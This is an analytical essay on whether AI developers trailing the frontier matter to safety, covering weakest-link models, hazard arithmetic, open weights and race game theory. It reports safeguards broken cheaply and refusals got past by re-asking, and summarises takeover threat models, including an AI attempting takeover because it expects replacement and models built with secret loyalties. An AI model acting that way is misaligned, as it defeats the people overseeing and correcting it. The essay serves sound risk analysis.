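# Whether laggard AI developers matter to safety when a few leaders hold the frontier

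## The weakest-link claim and the reply that laggards are behind

Companies in the United States, China and Europe train large general-purpose AI models. They differ in how capable their best models are and in how much care they take to prevent harm. Care here includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests, guarding it against theft and sometimes withholding it from release. A common view in AI safety is that the least careful company determines how safe everyone is, because one developer that skips these precautions can cause a disaster that the others' precautions do nothing to stop.

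*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) states the broadest version of the claim, that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everybody, much as a disease can spread from one country to another. On this view, basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a priority wherever anyone builds or deploys AI. The research organisation FAR.AI stated a narrower version in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". FAR.AI had measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. An attacker who can choose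 among the four will use one of the vulnerable models, so the safeguards on the other two provide little protection. But FAR.AI's claim covers only models at the frontier, the highest capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. The reply to the broader claim starts from that restriction.

The reply is that a developer months behind the frontier has less dangerous systems to be careless with. The harm a model can do when its safeguards fail depends on its capabilities. A developer that trails by six months has roughly what the leaders had six months ago. The world has already lived with that level of capability for half a year, and network defenders have had that time to adjust. On this view, the laggard's carelessness adds little risk, and the company to worry about is the least careful of the leaders.

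DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched the abilities of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that this posed little specific risk, even though anyone could download DeepSeek's model and it had fewer protections against misuse, because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning skill and nothing outright dangerous. The article also qualified this reassurance. It appeared just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which it described as the first model to show a certain level of capability related to bioweapons. A laggard that matched Claude Opus 4 would therefore have reproduced a more dangerous capability than general reasoning.

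The reply is therefore strongest for models below a danger threshold, a level of capability above which a model can contribute to severe harm if its safeguards fail. A model above that threshold can still be dangerous even if it is less dangerous than the frontier models. The half year of experience is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the leaders kept a capability behind working safeguards all that time, six months without incident is little evidence of what would happen if the same capability had no safeguards.

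### The lowest dike

Economists have terms for this disagreement. A public good is a benefit that everyone shares whoever pays for it, and economists traditionally assumed that its amount equals the sum of individual contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that other rules are possible and matter in practice. His example is Anarchia, a flat, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land running down to the shore and builds a dike along that stretch of coast. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so the extra height of the other dikes protects no one.

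The island follows the weakest-link rule, X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is each individual's contribution and X is the community's resulting protection. Under the best-shot rule, X = max(xᵢ), only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer had in mind cases where any one person's effort might secure a single prize of overwhelming importance. The ordinary summation rule is X = x₁ + x₂ + … . Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to AI safety. Shared standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties, which is close to summation. A breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, would be a best shot, since everyone could adopt it once someone had found it. They treat unsafe development as the weakest-link case.

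Both sides of the argument about laggards use the weakest-link rule, which sets safety at the lowest level of care among developers, but they disagree about which developers to include. Suppose two leaders have care levels of 8 and 5, and a laggard has 2. Applying the rule to all three gives a safety level of 2. Those who reply that laggards are behind apply it only to the leaders, which gives 5. This version is the frontier-only rule. The choice of rule also changes the practical advice. Raising the laggard's care from 2 to 4 doubles safety if all three developers count, but has no effect under the frontier-only rule. Raising the weaker leader's care from 5 to 7 improves safety only under the frontier-only rule.

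Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction*, covers the positions in between with a family of rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight. A weight of one on the smallest and zero on the rest gives the weakest-link rule, and a weight of one on every contribution gives summation. The reply does not quite fit this family, because it weights parties by capability, while the family's weights depend on how much care each party takes. In island terms, the laggard's stretch of shore faces shallower water, so a low dike there does no damage for now. But the water is rising all round the island, and some months from now it will be as high at the laggard's shore as it is today at the leaders'.

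Hirshleifer also drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from the island. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they count on others to make up the difference. Nobody can do this under the weakest-link rule, so the shortfall tends to be milder than under summation, while it is worse under the best-shot rule. His conclusion does not carry over to AI without further argument. An islander who builds a low dike saves some labour and risks drowning. A developer that skips a round of testing may save labour and also beat its rivals to market.

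Hirshleifer's corrected diagram also shows that if one of two islanders will build no higher than a certain point, the other has no reason to go above it, so the less willing islander fixes the height of both dikes. This claim about behaviour is separate from the claim that the sea comes in at the lowest point. People in AI make it as well. Anthropic warns in its own policy that the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". A laggard with fairly harmless models could still do damage by giving leaders a reason to lower their own standards. If the frontier-only rule is right, though, it is a poor reason, since the leaders' standards guard against the greatest dangers.

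### Behind and careless are separate facts

People who say that laggards do not matter sometimes make the stronger claim that recklessness and incompetence go together, so the most reckless developers will never get near the frontier. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this with two cases from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and played down a flaw in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries and still are. Pressure to bring products to market sooner and more cheaply seems to have led both to cut corners. These cases show that a careless company can be at the front of its field, though two cases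 cannot show how often carelessness helps a company succeed.

So capability and care need separate measurements. The research group Epoch AI measures capability by combining many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 with 169 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken over the top of the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are thus the leaders as of December 2026, though Google's place is the least settled. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compares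 models on specialist tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, calls Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

These rankings describe the best models that outsiders can use. Leaders can be further ahead in private. *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to leave time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on July 9.

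The laggards include Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. The best downloadable models trail the leaders by roughly three to seven months, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. xAI is a borderline case. Its Grok 4.5 was one of the four frontier models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July, but no xAI model appears among the October scores at or above 166.

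The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) broadly compares how careful AI companies are. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Together with the capability rankings, the grades give a tentative example of each combination of capability and care.

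| | More careful than most | Less careful than most |
|---|---|---|
| At or near the frontier | Anthropic (C+) | xAI (F), if it still counts as near |
| Months behind | Meta (D+) | DeepSeek (F) |

All of these placements are rough. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade any company received, so "careful" here means careful by the industry's standards. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and is the best of the trailing companies, but its grade was only a D+. There is a stronger case for calling xAI careless than for calling it a leader, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. DeepSeek has published no safety framework at all.

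The grades also favor open companies. Information sharing is one of the six areas the experts graded, and much of the evidence came from public documents, so a secretive company could score worse than its conduct deserves. A grade can also be too generous. Google DeepMind came third in the index with a C, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models whose safeguards were broken for under $300. A single score for care will hide cases where a company publishes a respectable framework but ships weak safeguards.

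The three companies with the best grades are also the three with the most capable models. This overlap probably explains why people often talk about laggards and careless developers as if they were the same. The pattern is loose, because the comparison covers only nine companies and there are exceptions such as xAI.

### Why an open-weight release is final

Several of the laggards also differ from the leaders in how they release their models, which bears on the argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an interface the developer controls. The most capable models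 in AISI's cyber tests have consistently been closed.

Open weights let a hospital or a bank run a model without sending data to an outside company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model once people depend on it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. But the inability to change or withdraw a model is also the source of the risk. A closed developer that discovers misuse can ban the user, add a filter, repair the safeguards or take the model down. AISI explains that the developer permanently loses these options after an open release, because copies can sit on private machines where nobody monitors them. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

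Open weights both strengthen and weaken the argument about laggards. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro may both have had weak safeguards on the day of release, but xAI could fix the model it serves, while DeepSeek cannot change the copies that others have downloaded. A carelessly released open model therefore remains available for as long as anyone keeps the files. However, its capabilities stay fixed, apart from what users add, while defences against it can improve. Open-weight models may also be less well protected in other respects. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst.

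Laggards can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laggard that can query a leader's model can train on the answers and gain part of that model's ability without repeating all the work that went into it.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from the first developer to others. One route is cheaper training. The price of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen for a decade as algorithms and hardware improved. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that this trend will make it harder to contain risks by controlling the models themselves.

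How much laggards matter to safety depends on how long the lag is, whether laggards are less careful than leaders, and what people do during the lag. The frontier-only rule would be a good guide for most purposes if the lag were several years, but would hardly differ from the weakest-link rule if it were a few weeks. If laggards were as careful as leaders, the two rules would give much the same answer and the length of the lag would matter less. The lag reduces harm only if people use it to prepare. If software companies fix the security holes that a frontier model can find before a laggard's model can find them too, the laggard's carelessness does little harm, but otherwise the lag only delays the damage.

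## How risk adds up across developers with different capabilities

One formula can combine the length of the lag, the laggard's carelessness and the state of the world's defences. It starts from the hazard, which is the chance that a disaster happens in a given month if none has happened before. Write hᵢ(t) for the hazard from developer i in month t. The world comes through a period safely only if it comes through every month with every developer, so the chances of safety multiply:

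P(no disaster) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ (1 − hᵢ(t))

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", here over all developers and all months. The total risk is one minus the result.

When hazards are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer as calculating the exact probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses this method. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), or about 11% in this case. This is slightly less than 12% because the later months count only if no disaster has happened earlier.

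The formula is therefore closer to the summation rule than to the weakest-link rule. A leader's precautions lower the total even when a rival takes none. The leading companies describe their situation similarly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers". It also quotes Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company promises effective protection only if "all relevant organizations" do about as much. Whether a laggard is a relevant organisation depends on what goes into hᵢ(t).

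Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one kind of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can query through the developer's own interface and lower for restricted access, and it can be above 1 for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. They count only the harm that AI adds, so a model that gives attackers no help adds nothing, however recklessly its developer releases it. The argument that laggards matter less because they are behind is right to that extent, but once a model does help attackers, careless release multiplies the harm.

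### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a careful leader crosses a danger threshold at month 0 and then has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each month. A careless laggard crosses the same threshold at month 6 and then has a 1% chance each month. In the first year, the leader poses this risk for 12 months and the laggard for 6. The chance of no disaster is 0.999¹² × 0.99⁶, or about 0.930, so the total risk is about 7.0%. The table varies one assumption at a time.

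| Assumption | Risk over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Laggard six months behind | 7.0% |
| No lag | 12.4% |
| Six-month lag, and defences remove 80% of every hazard from month 6 | 1.9% |
| Six-month lag, and only frontier systems are dangerous | 1.2% |
| Only frontier systems are dangerous, and the careless developer is a leader | 12.4% |

The lag removes a little under half of the risk. Most of what remains comes from the laggard, which alone would pose a risk of 5.9%, compared with 1.2% for the leader alone. The total would fall from 7.0% to 1.8% if the laggard became as careful as the leader, but only to 5.9% if the leader became perfectly safe. With these numbers, the frontier-only rule would direct safety efforts to the leader instead of the laggard, where they could reduce risk more.

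The frontier-only rule works well in the 1.2% case because that case assumes that a system behind the frontier poses no hazard, which is also the rule's premise. Even then, the risk returns to 12.4% if the careless developer reaches the frontier. The rule is therefore no reason to worry less about a borderline leader such as xAI.

Defences make a large difference here because they arrive just as the laggard crosses the threshold. If the same 80% reduction came three months later, at month 9, the total risk would be 4.5% instead of 1.9%. Most of the difference would come from the three months the laggard spent above the threshold before the defences were in place.

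Anterola and colleagues treat a cyberattack as a series of phases that must all succeed, so the chances of the phases multiply. Defenders can therefore make the whole attack 80% less likely to succeed by cutting the success rate of just one necessary phase by 80%. Gaining entry to a network is harder to stop, because an intruder can either trick an employee or exploit a software flaw. If each method independently works half the time, an intruder who tries both gets in 75% of the time. Fixing every software flaw would reduce that only to 50%.

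### Why a lag by itself only delays the risk

The example covers only one year, which makes the lag look more protective than it would over a longer period. Suppose the danger threshold stays fixed, defences do not improve and the laggard's monthly hazard is a constant h once it reaches that threshold. Over T months, the laggard would accumulate a hazard of hT with no lag and h(T − L) with a lag of L months. The lag therefore removes only L/T of the laggard's exposure.

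A six-month lag removes half of a laggard's exposure over one year, a tenth over five years and a twentieth over ten. In the example, the laggard's risk over five years is about 45% with no lag and about 42% with one. The lag makes a disaster less likely by any given date, but only by delaying it. To pose more risk than the leader over a period T, a laggard that trails by L must have a monthly hazard more than T/(T − L) times the leader's. For a six-month lag, that factor is 2 over one year and only 1.11 over five.

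Much therefore depends on when the dangerous period ends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect it to last a long time. It argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which could strike at many stages, including long after someone first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Solving the technical problem of alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would remove only one of these risks. If that is right, T could be many years, and a lag of some months would remove little of the total risk.

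The L/T result also assumes that nobody learns anything useful during the lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of research multiplies the hazard by 0.36. Six months at the same rate would multiply it by about 0.6, so a laggard that applied everything the leaders had learned in that time would start with a hazard about 40% lower. But a careless laggard is the least likely to apply that knowledge, and some of it may stay inside the leading companies. The 40% figure also depends on the model's assumptions, since, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

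Better defences can lower the hazard, and they can also raise the threshold, so that an attack that once needed a moderately capable model now needs a stronger one. Suppose developers gain one unit of capability a month and the threshold rises by g units a month. The gap between a developer and the threshold then closes at 1 − g units a month, so a laggard L units behind the leader crosses the threshold L/(1 − g) months after the leader does. A six-month lag delays the crossing by six months if g = 0 and by twelve months if g = 0.5. In the second case, the laggard in the example would add nothing to the first year's risk. If the threshold rises as fast as capability, a laggard that starts below it never crosses.

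A rising threshold can also overtake a released model. If g were 0.5, an open-weight model three units above the threshold would stop being dangerous after six months, provided its users had not improved it. People would still have the weights, but the attacks the model could help with would no longer work.

Some dangers depend on a third kind of threshold, which is an advantage over other people's systems. The three kinds respond differently to a lag:

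| Danger threshold | What a developer must have to be dangerous | Effect of a lag of L months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A set level of capability | The laggard becomes dangerous L months after the leader |
| Moving | A level that rises with defences | The laggard becomes dangerous L/(1 − g) months after the leader, or never |
| Relative | A large enough advantage over others | The laggard adds little, but a longer lag can make the leader more dangerous |

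### Misuse in hacking and biology

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can watch the largest training runs to learn how close anyone is to human-level AI. But if it fears AI that could help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, it has to worry about every model with that ability. The main case against the frontier-only rule for misuse is that this threshold is roughly fixed, so a laggard's model that crosses it is as useful to a terrorist as a leader's model was when it crossed.

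The case for the rule is that the leaders' newer models can protect everyone from older ones. Toner thinks that, to some extent and in some cases, defenders could use a GPT-6-level model to stop attacks by a GPT-5-level one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the argument to cybersecurity, where a leader's model could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if progress slowed so much that laggards caught up in quality, the leaders could still run more copies, and at higher speed, because they have more computing power. In the formula, frontier models would keep g high enough that the laggard's crossing came late or never.

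Pilz and colleagues are much less hopeful about biology. Even an excellent model for predicting protein structures may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. In biology, g could therefore be close to zero, which brings back the L/T result. They also note that some biological models need little computing power. Training AlphaFold, one such model, took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the language model GPT-3. A small developer that nobody counts as a leader could therefore be the first to cross a biological danger threshold, and a ranking of general-purpose models would not reveal this in advance.

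The frontier-only rule is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biology. But even in hacking, a stronger model doesn't protect anyone if its developer keeps it in-house for other work.

### Losing control of an AI system

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The frontier-only rule is more plausible for this risk, because a more capable system is better able to escape control and the most capable one is the hardest for anyone else to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build this into their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the hazard depends on how far the more capable of two firms is above a rising safety threshold.

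Gan's illustrative numbers show how steeply the hazard might climb. The model runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A lab six months behind on the same path would have faced less than a quarter of its own hazard when the leader finished. Gan stops counting there because he assumes the danger is then over. For example, the finished system could help to align its successors if people still control it. The laggard would avoid its most dangerous months if that system could help it too; otherwise it would reach them six months after the leader did. The figures rest on judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

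*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A laggard that reaches last year's frontier faces less danger from training, because others have already studied models of about that strength. But its model comes from a different training run, and a careless developer may not check whether the leaders' findings apply to it. The danger from use continues for as long as anyone runs the model.

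The case against the rule is that a leader's well-behaved AI may be unable to stop a laggard's badly behaved one. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives two main reasons. First, a defensive AI has to obey the law, because the company or government that runs it is liable for what it does. A private security AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers, while a rogue system can break into servers and hire people with stolen money. Second, a rogue system needs to win in only one field, if that is enough for a takeover. For example, strong defences against hacking will not help if the rogue system can make a sufficiently deadly pathogen. The essay acknowledges that the defenders would also have advantages, such as legitimate money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

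The same essay describes a takeover attempt by an AI that is superhuman only in some skills, such as hacking, and roughly human at long-term planning. Such a system might expect its developer to replace it within months and so attempt a takeover despite a low chance of success. If systems like this are dangerous, loss of control also has a fixed capability threshold, and laggards will reach it. The essay concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and its argument relies on scenarios because there are no past cases to study. For loss of control, Toner also declines to use the argument about adapting during the lag, because people have long experience of bad actors with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

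The disagreement comes down to whether the leaders' systems would actually protect the world from the laggards' systems.

### Using AI to seize power

A small group could also use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. If everyone had such systems, different groups could keep one another in check. The danger comes when a few people have much stronger systems than anyone else. This threshold is relative, and a developer that is behind has no such advantage over the leaders, so this risk is the best case for the frontier-only rule.

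A lag measured in months may understate that advantage. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a four-month lead would be about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. *Could a company overpower nations* makes a similar argument and adds that rival companies' systems might then be useless for defending against the leader's.

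*The polarity problem* uses three quantities to model whether one AI system could overpower the others: the time an attacker needs to develop an attack, the time a defender needs to develop a defence, and how far the defender lags behind. In the simplest version, the attack succeeds if it takes less time to develop than the lag and the defence's development time combined. Suppose an attack takes five months to develop and a defence takes three. A defender one month behind is ready after four months, in time to stop the attack, but a defender six months behind is ready after nine, which is too late. A shorter lag reduces this risk but increases the risk from misuse, so slowing the laggards down could reduce misuse while making it easier for one system to overpower the others.

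How careful the laggards are still matters. Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes to a coup that do not require exclusive access to the best AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, or someone inside a developer could build secret loyalties into a model that a government later uses. A laggard could supply such systems to its own country's army, and if it did not audit them properly, other companies' better models would not protect that country. The laggard's systems would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, which is a fixed threshold. Davidson and colleagues also expect a serious risk to remain where several companies are about equally capable, because the executives of any one of them, or senior officials, could misuse their position.

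### Many laggards with small hazards

Even if each laggard is much less dangerous than a leader, there may be many of them. With n laggards and one leader, and with small hazards, the laggards together outweigh the leader when

n × h(laggard) × (T − L) > h(leader) × T

Suppose the leader has a hazard of 1% a month, each laggard has 0.1%, and the lag is six months. More than 20 laggards would be needed to outweigh the leader over one year, but only 12 over five years. The number of laggards above a fixed threshold is also likely to grow. In an example by Pilz and colleagues, the companies that spend most on computing reach a dangerous capability first, smaller companies follow as training gets cheaper, and eventually a single individual can afford it. The researchers expect the growing number to make coordination harder and accidents and misuse more likely.

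The objection is weaker for misuse than the sum suggests, because attackers can choose among models, so the hazards are not independent. Once one freely available model gives a terrorist group all the help it needs, a tenth such model adds little risk, though more choice may bring in a few more attackers. For the same reason, persuading one of ten careless laggards to fix its safeguards would achieve little. The risk depends mostly on when the first model above the threshold becomes available without working safeguards, and any laggard can bring that date forward. The weakest-link rule fits this situation well, as long as it covers only developers above the threshold.

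Adding up each developer's risk is more reasonable for loss of control, since each developer's system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. Gan calculates the total risk for one to five labs, holding fixed the hazard that each lab produces at a given pace of research. The total rises with every lab added, even though the labs can respond to the extra competition by slowing down. This result depends on the particular numbers used and does not hold in general. Gan's labs are also equals, so the result is more relevant to adding leaders than to adding laggards. If many laggards train their models in similar ways, the models may share the same faults, which would make the total risk lower than the sum of the individual risks.

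Having more developers could even reduce the danger of a coup. If ten laggards are a month behind the leader, governments and rival companies have ten possible sources of AI they could use to resist one. If those laggards were two years behind, they would offer much less protection and could still add to the risk of misuse.

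## Whether being behind makes a developer less careful: game models and an experiment

The calculations so far gave each developer a fixed hazard, but real developers choose how careful to be, and their rivals may influence that choice. A developer that is behind might cut corners to catch up, and a laggard close behind might push a leader to cut corners too. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, which models what each party will do when its best move depends on what the others do. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own.

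### How a close rival makes a leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise succeeds. The losing teams' choices do not directly affect the risk.

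A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the leader and the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

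s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance.

The second team never builds anything dangerous in this example. It raises the risk by being close behind the leader and by minding losing so much that it would gamble if the leader slowed down. The formula does not include its actual level of care. Someone applying the frontier-only rule would correctly identify the leader as the source of the disaster but miss why the leader was careless.

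The model also provides a way to judge whether a lead is large. Full safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so Δ is the lead as a share of that reduction. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year and capability grows steadily, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. That is enough for full safety at an enmity of 0.5, but only for half of it at an enmity of 1. If full precautions would cause a three-year delay, the same lead would allow much less safety.

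When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster for n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. For any given set of capabilities, though, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two, so a team far behind them has no effect.

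Being behind does make a team less careful in another version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability. With n teams and enmity e, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and maximum enmity this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5 and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. But the most capable team still wins, so the risks taken by weaker teams cause no disasters. The danger is greatest when every team is weak, because even the winner will have chosen a low safety level.

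If a close race is dangerous because the second team minds losing, making defeat less painful should help. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms pledge half and value donated money 60% as much as winning it themselves, effective enmity falls by 37.5%. At an original enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64, with no change in any firm's capability.

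### When a laggard can still win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. In their model of two states, each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

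Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and m measures how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a developer's chance of winning by more.

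Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster under this mutual ignorance, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone's is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this finding by pointing out that public information can also reveal a wide gap, after which both sides compete less. In their model, public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive. Publishing measurements of the capability gap could therefore reduce competition or intensify it, depending on the size of the gap and how much a small lead is worth.

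The leader's beliefs about the gap can matter as much as the gap itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and some worry remained until the first test, even after calculations showed this was unlikely. The United States went ahead partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

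In an extension of the model, the losing state also affects the chance of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each state then relies too much on the other's precautions.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look more directly at what a laggard will do. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the laggard can catch up. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

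The laggard's behaviour depends on its capability and on how hostile the two states are. It holds back from deploying a risky version if it is far behind, because cutting corners gives it little chance of winning, or if it is only moderately hostile. In both cases the danger rises if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will deploy a risky version while it is behind, so the danger falls if it catches up and no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is close enough to win by taking a shortcut but not by running fairly. Its willingness to gamble may also lead the other state to deploy early, before the laggard can.

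A longer lead may not always make everyone safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader sees that the second team is tempted to cut safety, and lowers its own safety just enough to remove that temptation. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard can act on the temptation. A laggard that is somewhat behind could therefore be more dangerous than one that is level or one that has no hope of catching up.

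Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. Large enough improvements reduce the risk. A leader that shares safety methods with a laggard might therefore want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it.

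### When a leader will wait for a follower

In the models above, a leader slows down only as much as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh ask when a profit-seeking leader would stop altogether and let its rival catch up. They wrote in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were voicing support for slowing frontier development.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A hazard arises only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, so the model assumes the frontier-only rule. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

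A firm's profits grow at rate α per unit of capability it gains and shrink at rate β per unit its rival gains, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival reaches it. Once level, the firms wait for the threshold if they are moderately above it and then advance together at speed g.

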